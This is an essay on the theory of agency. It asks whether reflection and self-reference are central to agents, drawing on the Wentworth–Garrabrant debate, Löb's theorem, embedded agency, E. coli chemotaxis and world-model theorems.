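# Self-reference and the general theory of agency: is reflection central to agents, or only to reflective ones?

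## The disagreement and the logic behind it

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system whose behaviour can usefully be described as steering its surroundings towards some outcomes and away from others. A chess program, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a cat, a person and a firm all fit that description. A general theory of agency would cover all of them with the same mathematics. An observer could use it to work out whether a physical system is an agent, what it is steering towards, and what it must have inside it to steer well. Nobody has such a theory. The people who want one mostly work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and they want it to apply also to machines nobody has built yet.

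Reflection is an agent's reasoning about its own reasoning, beliefs, choices or design. A person reflects when she doubts her own memory, or plans around being tired tomorrow. Self-reference has troubled mathematicians for over a century, because statements that refer to themselves lead to paradoxes and to proofs that certain things cannot be done. Agent theorists disagree about how much these problems matter to a theory of agents. Some think reflection is the main obstacle to such a theory, while others think that most agents never reflect and that a general theory should come first.

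### The exchange under "The Plan"

The dispute took its present form in December 2021, in the comments on John Wentworth's blog post *The Plan* (2021). Wentworth proposed a research programme for alignment that would start by clearing up basic confusions about agency, and gave it better than even odds of working in time, with perhaps 10 to 15 years to go before AI became dangerous. That estimate needed defending because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had worked on the foundations of agency for years and made slow progress.

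Wentworth answered that MIRI had not asked quite the right questions. Its researchers wanted to know how to build an AI with certain good properties, such as values that stay the same when the system rewrites itself, and understanding agents in general came second. The main example was MIRI's work on proof-based decision theory, in which an agent chooses by searching for formal proofs about what each action would lead to. Nobody trying to understand how *E. coli* makes decisions would start there. Wentworth had a similar complaint about MIRI's models of agents that build copies of themselves. On this view, a broader theory should be easier to find, because biology, economics and machine learning offer many agents to test it against, and more useful, because it would apply to new kinds of system. Wentworth added that MIRI was still the best organisation at this sort of work.

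Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed about the history. The institute's staff had turned over almost completely between three periods (2001–2013, 2014–2016 and from 2017), yet Garrabrant thought all three groups had aimed at roughly the same thing, agency in general, because it is a natural topic that people keep arriving at. Garrabrant also argued that the main evidence against this view, MIRI's use of theorem provers to model agents, in fact supported it. Real agents look nothing like theorem provers, so a group with one specific kind of agent in mind would have rejected the model. MIRI kept it because its researchers could establish results about theorem provers and did not care what an agent was made of. Garrabrant granted that the published papers leaned more towards AI than the ideas behind them, and that early MIRI may have favoured single, unified agents over distributed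 ones.

Both readings fit the facts. A physicist who studies frictionless planes may want to understand motion in general or only planes, and the choice of model does not settle which. In reply, Wentworth fell back to a narrower claim that is harder to dispute, that a vision of the general theory had been behind MIRI's work all along but the work had not aimed at it directly. One example is logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Wentworth thought its central criterion would probably apply to a bacterium but would add little there to what older theorems already give, and that the method is interesting because of problems of reflection. Wentworth accepted that reflection is an important bottleneck, meaning a problem whose solution would allow progress on others, but such a singular focus on it seemed odd for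 anyone aiming directly at a general theory.

Garrabrant suggested that the two of them might differ on how central reflection is to agency. It might be important to distinguish the bacterium from the human by whether they reflect, in which case Wentworth was studying agents in general and MIRI was studying "reflective agents", those that have a model of themselves and use it to decide what to do. Garrabrant also asked whether reflection would be central to "FOOM", the old slang for a very fast rise in AI ability driven by AI improving AI.

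Wentworth thought the diagnosis was right and expected reflection to be "a pretty central part of the path to FOOM", but also expected it to be far easier to analyse once the non-reflective foundations were in place. Wentworth admitted that impossibility results in logic and computing give an outsider good reason to expect the opposite. The optimism rested on a hunch that the theory would first explain how a map much smaller than the territory can still support sound reasoning, then how "what if" questions arise from such maps, and then how those questions draw a line between an agent and its surroundings. The idea seems to be that an agent's model of itself would by then be one more small map of a large thing.

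Garrabrant and Wentworth ended up closer than they began, and each endorsed the other's programme. Garrabrant said MIRI's emphasis had moved from reflection in 2014 to embeddedness and then to abstraction, and he thought progress on abstraction would greatly change how people think about reflection. Another commenter, Adam Shimi, asked whether Wentworth would see progress for the general theory if MIRI's problems were all solved overnight. Wentworth said he would, because any real solution must bring a good deal of general theory with it, and he would distrust one that didn't. Both men agreed that the dependence runs one way, so one could understand bacteria before humans but not the reverse.

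### Three questions in one

The exchange runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Is reflection part of agency as such, so that even an account of a bacterium would have to include it?
- Is reflection what holds up the theory, whether or not every agent has it?
- Will reflection be central to a rapid growth in AI capability?

Progress on a general theory of agency can depend on understanding reflection even if most agents are not reflective. For example, if the notion of a goal becomes precise only for agents that can examine and revise their goals, a theorist studying bacteria would be stuck until someone understood reflection. Conversely, every agent might contain a trace of reflection that is simple to describe and doesn't delay work on the theory. The growth question is different in kind because it concerns what AI systems will do, so observations of AI development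 bear on it more than any theorem does.

Wentworth holds that reflection matters a great deal for growth and is one important bottleneck for the theory, but is still the wrong place to begin. Garrabrant's position is harder to state than the usual account suggests. In the exchange, he raised the growth question without answering it, and he never claimed that reflection limits progress on the whole theory. That claim is Wentworth's reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to choose MIRI's path. In his view, anyone who thought reflection was the "taut constraint", the one limit that actually holds back progress, would have worked much as MIRI did.

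### What MIRI's record is worth as evidence

The same point affects a side dispute about how hard the general theory is. If MIRI spent years on the theory and made little progress, it is probably hard, but if MIRI spent those years on something else, its record is weaker evidence of that. Wentworth took the second view, having found the general problem tractable in his own experience.

Garrabrant argued that MIRI's target was close enough to Wentworth's that Wentworth should count MIRI's lack of progress at least as heavily as if MIRI had pursued Wentworth's goal for half as long. Over the previous decade, MIRI had employed an average of about four agent-foundations researchers visible enough for outsiders to judge their progress. That makes about forty researcher-years, or twenty when halved, which Garrabrant considered a small amount of work. Garrabrant also thought the problem might well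 get considerably more attention in the next decade than it had in the last.

The factor of one half is a judgement for which Garrabrant gave no derivation, but its rough size seems right and the conclusion is modest. Twenty researcher-years without a solution are strong evidence against the idea that a handful of good people could solve the problem in a few years, but almost no evidence against the idea that it takes several hundred researcher-years. Wentworth's forecast in *The Plan* of a workable paradigm within about five years (by the end of 2026) is uncomfortably close to the first idea, though Wentworth was counting on other people's work as well. First-hand experience of fast progress is also weak evidence for a short timeline, because early steps can be quick in a field whose later steps are hard.

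### A program that contradicts its predictor

The impossibility results that Wentworth set against this optimism all use the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised in 1891. Suppose someone claims to have listed every infinite row of 0s and 1s. We can build a new row by taking the first digit of the first row, the second digit of the second row and so on down the diagonal, and flipping each one. The new row differs from every row on the list in at least one place, so the list was incomplete.

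The version that matters for agents replaces rows with programs. Suppose `predict` is a program that takes the code of any program, together with an input, and always returns a correct forecast of whether that program will answer "yes". Then write this:

```
def contrary(x):
    return "no" if predict(code_of_contrary, x) == "yes" else "yes"
```

`contrary` answers "no" if `predict` returns "yes", and "yes" otherwise. The forecast is wrong either way, so no such `predict` can exist. Keller (2010) uses a program of this type in *The Recursion Theorem* to prove that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program accepts the input.

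The argument still allows a predictor to be right about nearly every program anyone cares about, and even about `contrary`, provided that `contrary` has no access to the forecast. The problem arises when the forecast affects the behavior being forecast. This can always happen with a reflective agent, because an agent that predicts its own choice and remains free to choose differently is both the predictor and the one being predicted.

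The example also takes something for granted, since `contrary` has to contain its own code. That looks like an infinite regress, because the code would have to include a copy of the code, which would include another copy. Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that there is no regress. In words, Kleene's recursion theorem is that a program can always have access to its own complete code. More exactly, take any computable procedure f that accepts a program's code and an input. There is then a program z which, on every input x, does just what f does when given z's own code and x:

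z(x) = f(z, x)

In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Moschovakis (2010) gives a one-line proof, which can be spelled out as follows. Let S(p, y) be the routine operation that fixes the first input of a two-input program p at y and returns the code of the resulting one-input program. Let e be the program that, on inputs t and x, computes f(S(t, t), x), and let z = S(e, e). Running z on x means running e on inputs e and x, which gives f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x). The proof works by giving a program its own code as input, the same diagonal move as Cantor's. As a first application, Moschovakis derives a machine that starts on a blank tape and prints a full description of itself.

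Any ordinary programming language lets a program access a complete description of itself, but a program cannot in general reliably predict what its own code will do. Self-reference alone is often harmless in language too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) points out that "This sentence contains four words" refers to itself and is merely false. "This sentence is not true" produces a paradox because it combines self-reference with truth and negation.

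### Löb's theorem

A second group of results concerns proof in formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to code the sentences and proofs of such a system as numbers, so that the system can express facts about what it proves. TheTOKEN □P means "P is provable in this system". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability, and three years later Martin Löb answered with a more general result.

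Everything that Peano arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true. One might therefore expect the system to prove, for each sentence P, that if P is provable then P holds: □P → P. Löb showed that it can do so only in the trivial case where it already proves P itself. As a formula, which the system can also prove about itself:

□(□P → P) → □P

The proof needs three facts about provability. First, if the system proves A, it also proves □A, the statement that A is provable. Second, the system proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. Third, the system proves that if A is provable, so is □A. Now suppose the system proves □P → P.

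1. Build a sentence B that is provably equivalent to □B → P. In effect B reads: "if this sentence is provable, then P". A standard result, the diagonal lemma, guarantees that such a sentence exists, much as Kleene's theorem guarantees programs that contain their own code.
2. Assume □B. Then □B → P is provable, because it is equivalent to B. It is also provable that B is provable. Put these together and P is provable. So the system proves □B → □P.
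3. The system proves □P → P by supposition, so it proves □B → P.
4. But □B → P is just what B amounts to. So the system proves B, therefore □B, and therefore P.

The sentence in step 1 resembles the one in Curry's paradox, "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." The same reasoning applied to that sentence proves that Santa Claus exists. Löb replaced "true" with "provable", which turned the paradox into a theorem.

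Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is a contradiction. A contradiction is false, so "if a contradiction is provable, then it holds" is equivalent to "no contradiction is provable", which means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. A consistent system of this strength therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

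An agent that believes only what it can prove cannot fully trust its own proofs. If P is a conjecture about prime numbers that the agent will never prove, the agent cannot even establish that *if* it proved P, P would be true. It can be a perfectly reliable reasoner and still be unable to endorse its own reliability. The same limit applies when it considers another agent that reasons as it does, including a successor that it builds or turns into. Forbidding sentences that mention themselves would not help, because the limit comes from a system's ability to describe its own proofs. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975 that, within the logic of provability, one can replace a self-referential sentence of this type with an equivalent one that does not refer to itself. For instance, the sentence "I am not provable" is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent.

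These theorems apply to agents that hold beliefs as theorems and demand certainty. Bacteria do not do this, and people do it at most briefly. The theorems do not settle whether agents that reason with probabilities face the same obstacle.

### Self-reference, reflection, self-models and embeddedness

Participants in this debate often use "self-reference", "reflection", "self-model" and "embeddedness" almost interchangeably. A sentence, program or model is self-referential when it refers to itself, directly or through something that depends on it. Reflection is a kind of reasoning. A self-model is the part of an agent's model of the world that represents the agent. Embeddedness is a physical fact about where the agent is and what it is made of.

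Self-reference can occur without reflection, as in Moschovakis's self-printing machine, which has its complete code but does not reason about anything. Whether reflection can occur without self-reference is more contentious, and the logician Thomas Bolander has argued that it largely can. Combining the two can lead to contradiction. Richard Montague proved in 1963 that a theory of arithmetic becomes inconsistent when one adds a predicate for "knowable" with a few natural properties, roughly that whatever is knowable is true, that this fact is itself knowable, that arithmetic is knowable, and that one can know what follows from what one knows. The contradiction comes from a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not knowable".

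Bolander wrote his doctoral thesis on restricting such principles, but he told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, that he later came to prefer a different remedy. It treats knowledge as an operator that can be applied in layers (knowledge of facts, knowledge about that knowledge, and so on), with no way for a statement to refer to itself. People seem to manage with very few layers. Children master the second at around four and the third at around seven or eight, and adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth. Bolander tentatively concluded that paradoxes of self-reference may matter more for the foundations of mathematics than for computational agents.

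That is good evidence that useful reflection can be shallow, but weaker evidence that shallow reflection will always be enough. Bolander himself noted that an agent with a fixed number of layers fails at any puzzle that needs one more. He left open whether highly introspective agents will eventually need the sentences that layering excludes. An agent that wants to trust a successor exactly as capable as itself is an obvious candidate, because it has no higher layer from which to judge the successor.

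*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the fullest treatment of embeddedness. It contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold the entire game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Agents like her differ from Alexei in four ways: they have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

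Emmy faces a difficulty that Alexei doesn't, because her map of the world is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a cartographer who must map the final route of an unfinished road, while the builders read each map and then build so as to prove it wrong. The builders behave like `contrary`, so no map can be accurate. If they only adjusted the route a little in response to each map, one map might still be accurate after they had read it. Such a map would be a fixed point, a value that a function returns unchanged. Game theorists use fixed points to avoid the same problem. In rock-paper-scissors, a firm prediction of either player's move fails once that player learns of it, but the prediction that each player picks every move with probability one third still holds, because neither gains by departing from it.

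Size is a separate difficulty. An agent inside its world cannot model that world in every detail, because the model would have to include the whole agent, and the model is only part of the agent. This does not contradict Kleene, because a program can carry its own code in compact form but generally has to run that code to find out what it will do. If it runs a full copy of itself, that copy starts another copy, and the process never ends.

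Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four marks as separate; an agent can improve itself, for example, only because it is made of parts. Even so, only one of the four is reflection. A bacterium has the other three marks without having any thoughts about itself. It has a leaky boundary instead of clean channels, is much smaller than its surroundings, and is made of the same chemistry as the broth it swims in.

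## E. coli: an agent without a model of itself

*Escherichia coli* is a gut bacterium that finds food without a nervous system. Biologists understand how it does this better than they understand almost any other behaviour. This makes the bacterium a natural first test for a general theory of agency, and Wentworth kept returning to it in the 2021 exchange.

### Climbing a gradient

The cell swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When the motors at their base turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run". When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which points it in a new direction. A run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. The cell controls when it tumbles but not which direction it faces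 afterwards. If the sugar concentration has been rising, the next tumble comes later, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it and the cell drifts towards the source. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

E. coli compares the current concentration with that of the recent past, which requires a memory. A cell this small cannot usefully compare the concentrations at its two ends, because jostling by water molecules turns it around before it could measure the difference reliably.

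The signal starts at receptors in the cell membrane. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* lists five types: Tar and Tsr, which are abundant and respond mainly to amino acids, and the rarer Tap, Trg and Aer. Trg responds to sugars such as galactose and ribose. An enzyme attached to the receptors, CheA, adds phosphate to a small protein, CheY. CheY carrying phosphate diffuses to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When sugar binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run continues.

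With only this mechanism, a cell in rich broth would keep CheA switched off and hardly ever tumble. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* (Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower system that prevents this. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Both enzymes respond to how active the receptors are, so methylation gradually cancels the current concentration's effect on receptor activity. This adjustment takes several seconds. Until it is complete, the number of tags reflects the concentration a few seconds ago while the binding sites reflect the concentration now, and CheA's activity depends on the difference.

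Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured this system in single cells. They held bacteria in place under a microscope and raised or lowered the surrounding concentration by 10%. Instead of sugar they used MeAsp, a chemical relative of the amino acid aspartate that *E. coli* can sense but cannot digest. CheA activity changed within a fraction of a second and then returned to its earlier level with a time constant of about 10 seconds. From this response, the noise in CheA activity and the tracks of free-swimming cells, they worked out how much information about the changing concentration reaches CheA. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The rate came to

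I ≈ 0.22 g² bits per second,

where g is the steepness of the gradient, meaning the relative change in concentration per millimetre. If the concentration rises by about 20% per millimetre, the cell gets roughly 0.01 bits per second. It would need about one bit per run to know whether it is heading uphill, so it gets about a hundredth of that.

Such a poorly informed cell still makes progress. Mattingly and colleagues derived an upper limit on the climbing speed v of any run-and-tumble swimmer with swimming speed v₀:

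v/v₀ ≤ F √(I ln 2 / 12D)

Here D is the rate at which random jostling turns the cell off course, and F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the cell tumbles (about 0.53 for a typical *E. coli*). At 0.01 bits per second, the limit is around 6% of swimming speed. Real cells reached about two thirds of the limit.

Two thirds is a good score for using information, but the cell takes in far less information than it could. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria sense about as well as physics allows, given that molecules arrive at the receptors at random. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested this with aspartate in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025). In shallow gradients the cells captured at best about 1.4% of the information that the arriving molecules carry, and lost the rest to noise in their own signalling.

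Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, thinks this loss matters less than it seems. A slime mould such as *Dictyostelium* estimates which way the gradient points and moves that way, so a noisy estimate sends it in the wrong direction. *E. coli* never estimates a direction. All directions are equally likely after a tumble and only the length of the run varies, so noise lengthens some runs and shortens others, and in a shallow gradient the errors cancel on average. This argument takes the strength of the cell's response as given, but a cell with less noise might be able to respond more strongly and climb faster. In simulations by Mattingly and colleagues, ideal cells that used every arriving molecule did climb faster, by a factor that *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) describes as "a few-fold", though real cells still steer reliably while almost never knowing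 which way they are going.

### What the cell has inside

An observer can predict the cell's drift by treating a higher concentration as its goal, but no part of the cell stores that goal. The only target value inside is the resting level of activity to which methylation returns CheA, and that level is much the same at high and low concentrations. The cell drifts up the gradient because binding suppresses tumbles. If binding promoted them instead, the same parts would take the cell down the gradient. The goal also depends on whether the observer looks at the mechanism or at what natural selection favoured. The cells in the 2021 experiments climbed towards MeAsp, which they cannot eat, so they succeeded by the first standard but failed by the second, under which the goal was food.

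The methylation level is the best candidate for a world model. It tracks one fact about the surroundings, the recent background concentration, and the cell uses it. *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model* supports this reading by proving that a system that adapts fully to a class of signals must, under some technical conditions, contain a part that can generate those signals. *E. coli* adapts to constant concentrations, and generating a constant only requires something that holds a value, as the methyl tags do.

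People have long argued over whether that counts as a model. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby titled their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", but their theorem proved less than the title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They take an agent with internal state x and an environment with state y, and let an observer pick a set G of acceptable pairs (x, y). The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the coupled system never leaves once inside. The observer can then interpret each internal state x as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in R. When the agent moves to a new state x′, the new pair is still in R, so the new belief is also true.

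Such beliefs can be trivial. If every environment state can accompany every internal state, the agent "believes" only that anything is possible. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer supplies the goal and the beliefs, and that a different observer might attribute different ones. Their proof covers deterministic systems, so it applies to a noisy bacterium only as an idealisation. The set G may concern only the agent's own states, as when an animal keeps its body temperature steady. Even then the beliefs are about the environment, so an agent can regulate itself without a model of itself.

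*E. coli* seems to be an agent without a model of itself. In a still gradient, every change the cell senses comes from its own swimming. Unlike an agent that modelled its own motion, *E. coli* has no way to consider whether the concentration rose because it swam up the gradient or because sugar drifted past. When Mattingly and colleagues added attractant around cells they had fixed in place, the signalling responded as it would in a cell swimming up the gradient.

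The cell is nevertheless in a causal loop with itself, because its movements determine what it senses next. Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, analysed how information flows from the surroundings to the cell's internal signal and from that signal, through swimming, to the cell's later surroundings. In shallow gradients these two flows alone determine how well the cell navigates, and simulations of *E. coli* matched the predicted relation with no adjustable parameters. A cell that reacts too strongly can navigate badly even when both flows are high. Any agent that acts on what it senses is in such a loop. This loop differs from the one in the program `contrary`, which breaks its own predictor, because the bacterium contains no forecast of its behaviour that it could contradict.

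E. coli can steer even without the memory, though less well. Kargeti and colleagues deleted the gene for CheR and let the mutants evolve on soft agar for 30 rounds, selecting for spread. The mutants did not spread at first, but by the end the best lines spread about half as far as the original strain. They also drifted up gradients in liquid, without the short-term adaptation that biologists had thought essential. Strains without receptors, CheA or CheY never recovered. A bacterium can therefore steer somewhat with little more than a sensor and a link to the motor.

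### The asymmetry and Garrabrant's doubt

Wentworth argued for starting with such creatures because of an asymmetry that both men accepted, in which bacteria come before humans. He thought a sound piece of foundational theory need not solve MIRI's problem of self-copying agents, but that solving the problem would require the theory.

The asymmetry is plausible, since people also have goals, leaky boundaries and too little information. But it is only a reason to study agents in a certain order, and the hard part could still come late. There is also more than one way to understand a bacterium. Biologists have identified the proteins in this pathway and measured how fast they react, but they still disagree about whether the cell is good at its task, and no one has learned from this work what makes something an agent in general.

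Garrabrant was less sure that the bacterium and the human differ in kind. The actions of *E. coli* fit the description of an optimiser searching for actions that would be good *if this optimiser output them*. That description refers to itself, so it involves some reflection. On soft agar, for example, a colony eats the nutrients around it and so creates the gradient that it then follows. A rule about when to tumble does well there partly because a whole population of near-identical cells follows it. The rule that survives looks like the choice of someone who asked what would happen if everyone like them did the same, though no cell reasons this way.

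Garrabrant therefore separated how an agent behaves from how it works inside. *E. coli* behaves as if a reflective process had chosen its actions, but its internal mechanism is not reflective. He thought mechanism mattered more, though researchers were much closer to defining agency by behaviour than by mechanism.

In reply, Wentworth located the reflection in the fitness function, the measure of reproductive success by which evolution selects. Humans have that kind of reflection too, but they differ in also having an explicit self-model inside their own world model. On this view, the remaining task is to work out the probable inner workings of agents from the fitness functions that shaped them.

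I think this splits the question of whether reflection is part of agency as such into two easier ones.

If an agent is anything that behaves as though selected for its consequences, then every agent has a trace of reflection. This poses little difficulty for the theorist, because a biologist can analyse selection from outside and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a cell that proves nothing. If we judge by mechanism instead, *E. coli* is an agent with no reflection. Many animals fall in between. An animal that predicts the effects of its own movements, so that it can tell them apart from outside events, has a simple self-model but need not reason about its own reasoning.

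### Primitive and reflective agency in philosophy

Philosophers of action are similarly divided. Tyler Burge argued in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) that agency begins well before thought and even before perception. On Burge's account, a creature acts when its behaviour is coordinated, serves a function for it and comes from the whole organism. A single-celled paramecium acts when it swims by beating its cilia, but not when a current carries it along. The runs and tumbles of *E. coli* seem to qualify as action too, and the account does not require a self-model.

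Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard put reflection at the centre. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt held that persons are distinctive because they have desires about which of their desires should move them. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that a self-conscious mind can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act, and so needs to endorse the impulse before acting on it.

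Neither Frankfurt nor Korsgaard denied that simpler creatures act. Frankfurt elsewhere distinguished a spider walking from a spider whose legs a boy moves with strings, and Korsgaard later counted animals as agents that act on instinct. Their claim is about persons, so it is compatible with Burge's. But it suggests a problem with Wentworth's order of study. The goal of *E. coli* is fixed by its wiring, and the cell cannot reject it. If a person's goals depend partly on what they endorse on reflection, a theory of goals that works for bacteria will need an addition to work for people.

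### World models as a product of selection

Wentworth hoped to infer mechanism from behaviour using what he called selection theorems. These are theorems that any process that selects systems for doing well at a certain type of task will tend to produce systems with a certain internal structure. The process could be evolution, the training of a neural network or competition between firms. Such processes rarely find the ideal design, but they tend to find designs that still work after small changes to the design or its surroundings. In 2021 Wentworth had informal arguments that this tendency explains, for example, why organisms and trained networks so often consist of separate modules, but he had no good formal version.

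The best-known recent result of this type came from Google DeepMind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, whatever its design. Their world has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state in full, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. A world model here is an estimate, for every state, action and next state, of the probability P that the action leads from the one to the other. Goals can consist of several steps, up to a maximum of n. The agent's failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent on any of these goals. Someone who knows only which actions the agent takes for which goals can then work out every P with an error of at most

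√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3, n = 100 and a failure rate of 10%, that is about 0.07.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent will pull the lever 100 times, and its first move commits it to one of two ways to succeed: having the door open at most k times, or having it open more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching near k = 30. An observer can therefore estimate the probability from the switching point, even if nobody can find anything that looks like a model in the agent's circuits.

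The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the next state need not encode anything about these probabilities.

The theorem does not apply to *E. coli*, which has one built-in goal, cannot be given others, and senses very little of its surroundings. Foresight would hardly help with its task either. In the model Mattingly and colleagues used, the best rule for when to tumble depends only on how fast the concentration is changing at that moment, so a map of the concentrations around the bacterium would not help.

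Later work relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can only partly observe. The extended theorem requires only goals with two alternatives. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, cites Wentworth and proves selection theorems for agents that do well on average rather than on every goal. The proofs build on bets between two options. If one option succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that gives up 5% of the achievable success must be choosing the worse option 7.5% of the time. Suppose two different histories call for opposite bets. An agent that rarely bets wrongly must be in different internal states after them, so it must have a memory.

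This result fits the bacterium more closely. The concentration can be the same after a rise as after a fall, but the better move differs, and the cell uses methylation to distinguish the two histories. But the theorem requires memory only where one option is clearly better and the agent usually picks it. A cell that gets a hundredth of a bit per second is close to guessing, so the theorem requires very little of it. This is consistent with the evolved strain that climbs gradients without the usual memory, though less well.

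None of these theorems requires a self-model. The observer recovers a model of how the environment responds to actions. If the environment includes a robot's arm, the model covers the arm but not how the robot chooses. Nayebi also derives internal variables that track which kind of situation the agent is in, and likens them to building blocks of emotion, but these are about the situation too. The theorems don't show that capable agents can do without self-models, because they treat the agent as Alexei at his video game, separate from the world it acts on. One would expect a self-model to become necessary for Emmy, whose world includes her own decision-making, but nobody has yet proved a comparable theorem for her case.

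### Natural latents and the five-year forecast

Wentworth's main result is about the world that agents model. The standard example in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time nobody can predict anything about the gas beyond what follows from its total energy, number of molecules and volume. Those three numbers are the right summary for any observer, human or not.

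A natural latent is a summary of this kind. Take a system with parts X₁, X₂ and so on. A variable Λ is a natural latent if, at least approximately, it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the parts carry no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: an observer can work out Λ from any one of the parts.

The concentration of aspartate in a well-stirred drop is a small example that meets both conditions. Each part is the number of molecules that reach a bacterium's receptors in a particular second. According to Mattingly and colleagues' figures, about 120,000 arrive per second at a concentration of one micromolar. A perfect counter could therefore estimate the concentration to within about 0.3% from any single second's count. Given the concentration, the count in one second carries no information about the count in another.

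Any two variables that meet both conditions carry the same information. Suppose another observer uses a variable Λ′ that also meets both. The observer can compute Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone and get the same answer. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent as well. Two quantities that are always equal and also independent must be constant, so Λ′ is constant given Λ, which means Λ determines Λ′. By the same argument, Λ′ determines Λ, so the two observers have the same concept, perhaps under different names.

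Natural latents apply to *E. coli* in that they identify concentration as a quantity worth tracking, and the bacterium does track changes in it. The concept requires no self-model, but it also leaves out goals and actions, so it is at most part of a theory of agency.

In 2021, Wentworth forecast a workable paradigm within five years and hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions by mid-2022. The 2025 update described natural latents as a major foothold, arguably the only rigorous one so far, and the search for the next one as wide open. Its list of unsolved problems includes how best to represent high-level information, how to derive high-level laws from low-level ones, and how neural networks store the structure of the world they learn from. A commenter doubted that natural latents were a foothold at all, arguing that the theory generalises from too few examples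 and groups together things as different as a particular tree and the concept of a tree.

The forecast's five years end in December 2026, and it looks wrong, although the world-model theorems are real progress of the sort Wentworth wanted. Where the work slowed down matters more to the dispute about reflection. Wentworth concentrated on abstraction and left reflection for later, and the obstacles on the 2025 list are all about abstraction. This is evidence against the view that reflection is the only thing holding up the theory, but it doesn't support Wentworth's hope that reflection will be easy once the foundations are in place, because they are not in place yet.

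### Whether there is one theory to find

Progress may also be slow because there is no unified theory to find. In the blog post *We are confused about agency* (February 2026), Cole Wyeth compares agency to life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and some limits, such as those of thermodynamics, but they work by many different mechanisms, and Wyeth suspects the same is true of agents. Wyeth thinks expected utility theory, in which an agent picks the action with the best average outcome by its own standards, works well for ideal agents, but sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of agents with limited time and memory. Wyeth treats "agent" as a loose cluster of systems that learn and plan in order to hit narrow targets. *E. coli*, which doesn't plan, would be at the edge of that cluster.

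Chemotaxis gives this view some support. Ordinary *E. coli* climbs a chemical gradient by comparing concentrations over time, the evolved mutants climb it without the usual memory, and slime moulds estimate its direction. But Das and ten Wolde found that information flow determines performance both for cells that compare concentrations over time and for cells that compare them between places. A general theory might consist of such results, which hold across mechanisms without describing any of them.

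One commenter on Wyeth's post argued that expected utility theory has anomalies, which usually point to a better theory, as they did for space and time before Einstein. Wyeth answered that outside physics, progress has rarely come from replacing one elegant theory with another. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth pointed out that any such theory would have to meet this condition, but that this does not show one exists.

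A third objection used Wyeth's own analogy to biology before Darwin. A naturalist at that time could also have pointed to a large literature and a working classification of species, and concluded that biology lacked no fundamental ideas. It is hard to notice that a concept is missing when nobody has thought of it yet. Wyeth replied that the study of agency already seems more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, but admitted to not knowing the history well. The objection seems right, but it would apply equally to a field that isn't missing a fundamental concept.

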